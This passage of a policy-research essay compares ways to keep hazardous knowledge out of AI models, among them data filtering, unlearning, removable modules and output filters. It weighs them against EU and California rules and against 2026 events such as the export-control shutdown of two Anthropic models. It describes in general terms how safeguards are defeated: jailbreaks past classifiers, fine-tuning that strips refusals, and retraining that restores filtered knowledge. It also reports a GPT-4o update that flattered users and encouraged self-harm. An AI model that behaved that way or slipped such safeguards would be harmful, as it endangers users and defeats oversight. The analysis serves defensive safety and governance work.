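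O'Brien welcomed the account but said it lacked details that other researchers would need to judge it. Wei had not described how thorough the filters were, how much useful knowledge the models lost, or whether Anthropic had replaced the discarded text with harmless text on related subjects. O'Brien's own team had found that this replacement prevented most of the damage to models' general knowledge of biology. It was also unclear whether the tests were exam questions or practical tasks, and whether Anthropic had run the experiments or was extrapolating from simpler ones. O'Brien argued that the loss to scientists need not rule out filtering, since a company could teach the removed material to a separate version of the model for registered researchers.

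The published evidence doesn't settle this part of the argument. In Anthropic's published 2025 experiment, filtering lowered the score on weapons questions by about three percentage points, which is consistent with Wei's description of a small effect. O'Brien and colleagues got a larger reduction on biology with little loss elsewhere, but their model knew much less biology to begin with. Anthropic could resolve much of the disagreement by releasing its unpublished tests, including the ones with search tools.

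O'Brien also argued that Wei's reasoning applies to hosted models, which have classifiers and monitoring to fall back on. He thought that without safeguards that survive tampering, open-weight models need methods such as filtering.

O'Brien has since become more pessimistic. In his autumn 2026 post, he writes that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight safety, because attackers can retrain the model or put the missing information in the prompt. He worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution and that his own paper was too optimistic. He now attributes the paper's view that search tools add little risk to "over-indexing on the chatbot era of Summer 2025". An agent that can read the literature, plan the work and carry out the parts that need only a computer may help even someone who already has the documents.

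O'Brien and Wei now largely agree about the weakness of filtering, but O'Brien proposes a different remedy. He wants open-weight developers to invest in methods that stop a model from reasoning about hazardous material even when the prompt contains it, and that survive tampering. No published method yet does both, and he thinks developing one will depend on new science, not only on scaling up known techniques.

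### Whether ignorance still helps when the facts are available

Filtering training data probably still adds protection, although Wei's argument could be extended to say that it is redundant. A provider needs some way to stop a model from using hazardous text it has just read, and that control should also stop the model from using hazardous knowledge in its weights. But experts have got past the best published classifiers, and an attacker who does so would probably get less from a model that first has to find and read the literature. The provider could also notice the model's searches.

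Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than other people at finding answers to technical questions online. An expert knows which search terms to use, which papers to distrust and which missing detail matters. Casper and colleagues say that models with expert knowledge may have the same advantage over models without it, but they know of no study that has directly tested this in large models.

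The abstracts in O'Brien and colleagues' test contained the answers, so the test did not measure whether a filtered model would have found the right papers or combined several of them. Prompts can now hold much more than an abstract. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, can process a million tokens at once. That is enough for perhaps a hundred scientific papers, although it is less than 1% of the distinct text that O'Brien and colleagues used for retraining. Somebody who already knows which hundred papers matter may not need the model to be an expert, but anyone else has to rely on the model to choose them.

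An experiment should therefore compare two strong models with the same search tools, one filtered and one not, on long tasks in a harmless subject that both would have to research. If the filtered model finished nearly as often and as fast, Wei's case against filtering would be very strong. If it kept choosing poor sources or missing errors, filtering would still be useful, at least as one layer among several.

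### Working out what the data left out

A model might be able to infer the missing information from the rest of its training data. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which language models inferred facts that no document in their training data stated. In one 2024 experiment, Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, and answer other questions about it, without working through the problem in writing. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns.

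This is worrying for filtering because a filter checks each document or token separately. Each distance in the experiment was harmless and revealed little on its own, but together they were enough to identify the city. However, the model already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to recognise it. Inferring a laboratory method that nobody has described to the model is much harder, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge this way from data that has passed a realistic filter.

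The protein models provide some of the most direct evidence, although they are not language models and do not reason in words. As the unfiltered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, their predictions of the effects of viral mutations improved by 0.196 on a correlation scale where 1 is perfect. Models that had never trained on viral proteins improved by 0.071, or 36% as much. They must have learned this from other proteins, so increasing model size was enough to restore part of the ability. The 36% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 13% to 60%.

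The researchers also trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter would have allowed. This raised its viral score from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which still scored 0.091 higher than the filtered one.

### Filtering hacking from a much stronger model

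Kimi K3.1 Pro is a more current test because it is close to the strongest proprietary models on many coding tasks. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, while trying to preserve general programming skill. The model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. AsiaOne also reports that the model still outperformed its predecessor.

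The filtering therefore had an effect, but a smaller one than the general improvement from one model to the next. One explanation is that a model that programs well can work out much of what an attacker needs to know. Another is that the model already had the knowledge before the filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so it could have kept any hacking knowledge that K3 picked up in pretraining. A version pretrained from scratch without the data would show which explanation is right.

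Strong models can also find things out by experiment. In one internal test, Moonshot AI had K3.1 Pro build a simulation of a walking human body. At first the figure collapsed within seconds. Over 167 rounds, the model diagnosed what had gone wrong and changed its approach, until the figure could walk for more than eleven seconds. The simulator showed whether each attempt had worked, so nobody had to give the model the solution.

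Filtering is probably weakest in subjects where a model can quickly test its ideas. A model can test an idea about a software flaw on a computer within seconds, but it can't learn how a virus behaves in living tissue without a laboratory. Some biological facts are also accidents of evolution that a model couldn't work out from general principles. Filtering may therefore keep a model ignorant of virology for longer than it keeps one ignorant of hacking, although more accurate biological simulations would narrow the difference.

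The filtered models in the published experiments were small and had little ability to reason their way around a gap in their training, so they can't show how well a more capable model would do. To find out, researchers would have to withhold a harmless but specialised subject from a current model's training, give the model plenty of time and tools, and measure how much of the subject it could reconstruct. They would also need to repeat the test with models of several sizes. If reconstruction improved faster than general ability, filters would have to become broader with each generation of models, which would increasingly limit legitimate users.

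None of the other methods avoids this problem completely. Deleting a module leaves the model with the same general knowledge to reason from as filtering does. Unlearning and circuit breaking might disrupt reasoning about the forbidden subject, but only while nobody tampers with the model. An output classifier checks an answer regardless of how the model reached it, so a provider that hosts the model can still block an answer the model derived for itself. However, the classifier may miss a dangerous idea that is too new to resemble any of its training examples.

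### Models that keep learning

Today's models mostly stop learning when training ends, and what they read in a conversation does not change their weights. A model that learned continually could turn information supplied during its work into permanent knowledge. A commenter on Roland and colleagues' announcement of GRAM asked whether removable modules or filtering would still be useful for such a model.

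There are two arguments that the limits would still help if a model could rebuild the missing knowledge from supplied text. The provider of a hosted model can monitor what it reads and intervene before it gives dangerous instructions. Rebuilding the knowledge also takes more computing than using existing knowledge, since the model might have to read millions of tokens of virology first. Both arguments hold for hosted models, but only the second applies to open-weight models, and the low cost of restoring capabilities to the protein models suggests that the extra computing may not deter people much.

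Modules would have a further difficulty, because GRAM relies on labels to keep virology separate. If a public version with its virology module deleted kept learning from unlabelled conversations, any virology it learned would have to go into the core, where nobody could switch it off. A provider serving everyone from one set of weights would also have to prevent what the model learned in an approved virologist's sessions from reaching the public.

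The provider might avoid both problems by leaving the modules attached while the model learns and switching them off when it answers the public. Much of the new virology knowledge might then collect in the virology module, as knowledge from unlabelled papers did in the pretraining experiment. Nobody has tried this. A useful first test would be to train a GRAM model on a long stream of mixed, unlabelled text, switch off one module at regular intervals, and check whether the core was gradually improving at that module's subject.

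## Whether controls on outputs are enough for governance goals

Output-level methods can be enough for one purpose and useless for another. Lawmakers, regulators and companies want to limit AI models for at least five reasons:

- to stop people misusing a hosted model
- to limit the harm from weights that a developer has released or a thief has stolen
- to give vetted users capabilities that the public does not get
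- to honour deletion requests, data licences and expiry dates
- to let an outsider check what a developer claims about its model

### What the EU and California require

The European Union and California both leave the choice of method largely to the developer. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The independent experts who drafted guidance on these duties assumed they would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's power to demand information or recall a model was due to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

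*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply. The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission accepts it as adequate. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta and Moonshot AI are not on the list. Providers that have not signed must show compliance in some other way.

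Under the Code, a provider may put a model on the market only after judging its risks acceptable, with a safety margin in case someone bypasses or disables the safeguards. The safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which covers jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and must suit how the provider releases the model. The Code's examples include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. None is compulsory. The list does not mention compartmentalisation, but it has an open-ended entry for emerging techniques.

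The robustness requirement may still rule out some choices. If a developer publishes the weights of a model with a hazardous capability, an output filter could hardly count as robust, because users can remove it. The same filter might well be acceptable for a hosted model.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires less. Large developers of frontier models must write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that developers must publish transparency reports, and that the law sets up a way to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. A committee analysis from the California Legislature called the bill "very light-touch". According to the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California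 SB 53* (2025), the law aims to increase transparency, but safety will also depend on developers taking care in proportion to the risks they can foresee.

SB 53 therefore does not seem to prescribe a layer either. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that state law sets no standard that a frontier model must meet before release. New York and Illinois have also built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California may soon go further. On 18 November, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

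### Why neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which covers copyright, privacy and safety, argues that deleting data from a trained model and keeping unwanted content out of its outputs are different goals, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. Research on machine unlearning began as an attempt to delete one person's data without discarding the whole model. With generative AI, researchers started using the same term for controlling outputs. A regulator who wants a particular outcome therefore has to know which of the two goals a method can achieve.

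An output filter leaves the information it blocks in the model's weights, where it can still affect what the model produces. If a law requires the removal of particular training data, blocking some of the model's answers will probably not satisfy it.

But a model can still produce content similar to what its developer removed from the training data. A model trained on many phone numbers may generate one that was deleted. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on openly licensed pictures. Some of these were personal photographs that included Mickey Mouse, and the model can generate images that closely resemble him. Users can also supply deleted information in a prompt.

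Removing more data would make such outputs less likely, but the developer has to decide where to stop. Bogen and colleagues point out that someone could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from a high school chemistry curriculum. Deleting everything in that curriculum would also remove a lot of harmless knowledge.

Neither method controls what people do with an answer. Suppose somebody already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks the model about a single chemical reaction in it. The answer may be harmless if given to almost anyone else but supply the one piece of information this person lacks. Both methods can also damage knowledge they were not meant to affect.

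Bogen and colleagues conclude that the interested parties often seem to care mainly about suppressing outputs, and that suppression may be the more useful subject for researchers who want to influence policy. They advise judges and regulators to expect reasonable best efforts. For example, a regulator might expect a company to remove specific data from a model and suppress related outputs, but not seek huge fines if the model still produced something similar. They also warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X".

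Their argument shows that removal offers no guarantee, but removal can still reduce what a model can do. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered hazardous biology questions much worse than the unfiltered one, and a regulator might reasonably value that reduction. Bogen and colleagues also doubted that the technical methods would improve much soon. Newer methods such as GRAM have since made removal easier for subjects that a developer labels before training, although deciding what to label remains just as hard.

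### Misuse of a hosted model

The case for relying on output controls is strongest when the provider runs the model itself. If the aim is to stop the public from getting help with a weapon, hazardous knowledge in the weights matters little as long as nobody can extract it. An output filter can block a hazardous answer whether the model learned the information in training, read it in the prompt or worked it out. Data curation and compartmentalisation affect only what the model learned in training.

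A provider can also change a filter within days when it finds a new kind of attack or too many false alarms. If it keeps records of who asks for what, it may notice a user collecting harmless-looking pieces of a dangerous procedure, a warning it would not get from removing data from the model.

Two theoretical papers show why a filter cannot offer certainty. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proves that no filter can reliably judge outputs by their meaning if the model follows instructions well enough and the user may know something about the text that the filter does not. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) assumes that certain cryptographic puzzles are as slow to solve as experts believe. Under that assumption, it proves that for some models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail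 to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that in some cases no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs.

These results rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show how often a good filter fails. Ball and colleagues accept that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways. A regulator that asks for reasonable efforts may be satisfied if misuse is difficult and the provider is likely to notice it. For a provider of a hosted model, the failures that expert testers keep finding probably matter more than the proofs.

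Output-level methods are therefore nearly enough for this goal, as long as the provider also monitors accounts and fixes flaws quickly. But someone who gets past the filter can draw on all the knowledge in the model, unless the developer has also curated the training data or ablated the relevant module. O'Brien and Anthropic's Jerry Wei essentially disagreed about whether this extra protection justifies the lost ability.

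### The order of June 2026

A provider can also withdraw a hosted model. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most capable models, and Anthropic had to disable both for all users. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later, on 26 June for Mythos and 30 June for Fable (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable model is back*, Fortune).

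The government's concern was probably that users could get round the models' safeguards. Kahn does not state the cause and describes the rules behind such decisions as opaque. But Anthropic then announced that it was working with the government on a shared way to assess the risk a jailbreak poses. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the first to join the effort. The government was also reportedly working with leading developers on voluntary cybersecurity standards that would make its decisions about new releases more predictable.

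The episode shows how much control a provider keeps over a hosted model, since Anthropic could switch both models off and later bring them back. The shutdown was also a crude remedy, because people who used Mythos to find and fix security flaws lost access along with everyone else. Kahn reports that the order also made customers, especially in Europe, more wary of depending on American models, and that more companies began to consider open ones.

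A compartmentalised model might allow a narrower response. If the government objected to one capability, the provider could ablate the module containing it for everyone and keep the rest of the model running. Nobody has tried this with a model this capable, and cybersecurity would be a difficult first case because so much hacking skill depends on general programming.

### Weights that a developer releases or a thief steals

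An output filter offers no protection once someone else has the weights. Bogen and colleagues point out that an open-weight model cannot provide its own system-level guardrails, so whoever builds a product with it has to add them. An honest company may add them, but someone planning an attack will not.

Refusal training does travel with the weights, but people routinely remove it. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. The developer also can't correct mistakes after releasing the weights. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update to the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

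For this goal, the developer has to limit what the weights contain, either by filtering the training data or by deleting a module before release. Both have held up better than the unlearning methods tested alongside them, but how easily the filtered protein models regained the capability suggests that neither would stop a determined group with the right data. Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which the developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses. It can then withhold the weights if it finds a serious problem.

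Theft is different because the provider doesn't choose which version a thief takes. Someone who steals a model protected only by output filters gets all of its knowledge. Compartmentalisation may not help much, because a provider that serves vetted virologists has to keep the virology module somewhere, and a thief could take it too if the provider stores it with the rest of the model. Storing modules separately, under tighter security, might limit the loss. A provider that filters its training data but keeps a second, unfiltered model for vetted users faces the same problem.

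Controls on outputs therefore depend heavily on cybersecurity. Under the Code of Practice, a provider must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, companies argued publicly over whether the US government should restrict open-weight models. The immediate cause was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of training on the outputs of American models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models, according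 to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

Anthropic did not sign. Its critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused it of using safety concerns to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He also argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

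Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control, but he disagreed with it about safety. According to Amodei, the letter claimed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years.

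Amodei noted that developers find it hard to apply guardrails to an open-weight model or monitor its use. They also cannot withdraw it. But outside researchers need access to weights to study tampering, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible.

Amodei called for mandatory safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and said the results should settle how risky open models are. He also mentioned a possible way to make open models safer: Anthropic's research with AE Studio on modular training, which produced GRAM. A developer could publish the core of such a model and keep the hazardous modules on its own servers. This might satisfy much of what both sides want, but it depends on a method that its inventors have not yet tested on an instruction-following model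 or against a strong retraining attempt.

Amodei accepted that the tests would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's cooperation. The Code of Practice has a similar gap, because the Commission's list of signatories includes none of the large Chinese developers.

### Giving vetted users more

Output-level methods seem well suited to giving different users different permissions, because the provider can relax the filter for people it has vetted. Bogen and colleagues stress that the danger of an answer depends partly on what the user already knows, and a provider can guess this better once it has verified the user's job and employer.

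Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so a provider cannot turn it off for one account as easily as it can turn off a filter. OpenAI's experience with Daybreak suggests this. A provider that expects to serve several groups could rely less on refusal training and more on filters, but that would leave fewer safeguards if someone got past the filters. Alternatively, it could use adapters or modules to give each group a different version of the model.

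Access control works even less well with open weights, because anyone who downloads the model can pass it on. A developer could publish a restricted model and give approved laboratories a fuller one, but a single leak would make the fuller one public. It would be safer to publish only the restricted model and let vetted users access the fuller one through a hosted service. Some users, such as a defence laboratory that cannot send its questions to an outside company, may need their own copy. The developer would then have to rely on contracts and on those users' security.

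### Deletion requests, licences and expiry dates

Some rules and contracts concern how a company uses data, regardless of what the model later produces. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions. Lawyers still debate whether and how that right applies to a trained model. Bogen and colleagues observe that suppressing outputs might not be a relevant remedy if somebody objects that a company trained on their data without consent.

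Exact removal usually means training a new model without the data. California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to answer a deletion request, and the business can extend this to 90. If that deadline also applied to removing the data from models, a provider that handled requests in batches every 45 days would need about eight full training runs a year, or four if it used the 90-day period. Some laws make exceptions where deletion would take disproportionate effort.

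Courts have sometimes accepted suppression instead of deletion. In 2019, the EU's highest court ruled that Google should stop showing certain links in response to searches for a person's name within the EU. It did not necessarily require Google to delete the information from its storage. Bogen and colleagues see this as the closest precedent for filtering a model's outputs. They expect regulators to judge such a filter by how hard it is to extract the information despite it.

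Suppression can also protect people when deletion cannot. Suppose a company removes everything about one person from its training data. A user might still supply that person's age and address, and the model might infer a medical condition from what it learned about similar people. In that case, only a control on the output would help. However, a filter may need to keep a record of the information it is supposed to block.

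Copyright infringement is also hard to filter, because US courts ask whether a work is "substantially similar" to the original in its expression, and there is no formula for deciding this. A filter strict enough to catch every infringing picture of Spider-Man would probably also block parodies, which the law may allow, and other superheroes in similar colours. An imperfect filter may still be a reasonable response to an owner who objects to the pictures users generate, but it does not address a complaint that the company trained on the work at all.

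Suppose a publisher licenses its archive to a developer for two years. After that, a filter could stop the model from quoting the archive, but what the model learned from it would still improve its other answers. With compartmentalisation, the developer could confine what the model learns from the archive to a separate module and delete that module when the licence ended. Mitchell and colleagues had uses like this in mind when they proposed dividing data by permitted use and expiry date.

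How well this would satisfy a contract depends on how the contract defines "delete". GRAM also lets a module's data update some shared weights, so deleting the module would leave some of the data's influence behind. A strict licence might require a design in which the archive never changes shared weights, such as one with a separate expert for each data source, but the developer would probably get less value from the archive.

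Removal requests from individuals are harder to meet than those from publishers. A company knows which files came from a publisher, but one person's details may be scattered across thousands of web pages that are not organised by name. Someone also has to decide what each request covers, such as whether a request to delete photographs includes family pictures or pictures in which the person appears only in the background. NULLs can make each of millions of documents removable, but a fact that appears in many documents collects in the shared weights. For most individual requests, a provider may be able to offer only suppression now and removal the next time it trains a model.

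Data curation is the right tool for material that a company should never have had. Bogen and colleagues give child sexual abuse material as a case where removal may be necessary but may still not be sufficient.

### Letting an outsider check a claim

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to confirm claims about how an AI system was made, how it behaves, what it can do and how safe it is. The evidence required depends on the claim. An outsider can check that a model refuses hazardous questions by asking it some, but its refusals give little evidence about whether it knows the answers.

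Even when the goal concerns only behaviour, passing a test leaves some uncertainty. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it answers n independent questions without a harmful response is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit for p of roughly 3/n. After 3,000 questions without a failure, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, so 10,000 similar attempts might produce ten harmful answers. This limit holds only if later users ask the same kinds of questions, and an attacker will look for kinds that the evaluator missed.

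To check whether the knowledge is absent, an evaluator needs access to the model without its safeguards. The Code of Practice partly meets this need by requiring providers to give independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. Providers must also tell the EU's AI Office how the risks compare with and without the safeguards, and normally may not delay an evaluator's publication by more than 30 business days.

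These rules would expose a hazardous capability hidden only by refusals and filters. They might not expose knowledge suppressed by unlearning, because it often returns only after further training. To test for it, an evaluator would need to fine-tune a copy of the model, as Che and colleagues did, and compare it with a model that had never learned the subject. This couldn't prove that the knowledge was absent, but it would give a minimum estimate of what a competent attacker could recover.

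An evaluator can test a model more easily than check a developer's claims about its training data. To verify that a developer removed every paper on a subject, an outsider would have to inspect trillions of tokens and then confirm that the model trained on those tokens and nothing else. Reuel and colleagues list verifying training data as an open problem. The developer may also have good reasons to keep the removed documents secret.

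Compartmentalisation lets a developer make a more testable claim. The developer could give an evaluator both the complete model and the ablated one, and the evaluator could measure how much knowledge of the subject the model loses when the module is removed and how quickly retraining restores it. The evaluator would still need to confirm that the public receives the ablated version. Filters have the same problem, because a provider can change them the day after a test. Reuel and colleagues list verifying systems that change over time among their open problems.

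Open-weight models have an advantage here because anyone can run these tests on exactly the model the public receives. For hosted models, outsiders depend on the access the law or the provider gives them. California has begun to build a system of auditors but does not yet require developers to use them. Moses describes one law that creates a voluntary scheme for accredited auditors and another that requires auditors to register from 2029. In September 2026, the governor also asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors who would work inside the companies. Such auditors could check which model version and filters were actually in use, and check again after each change.
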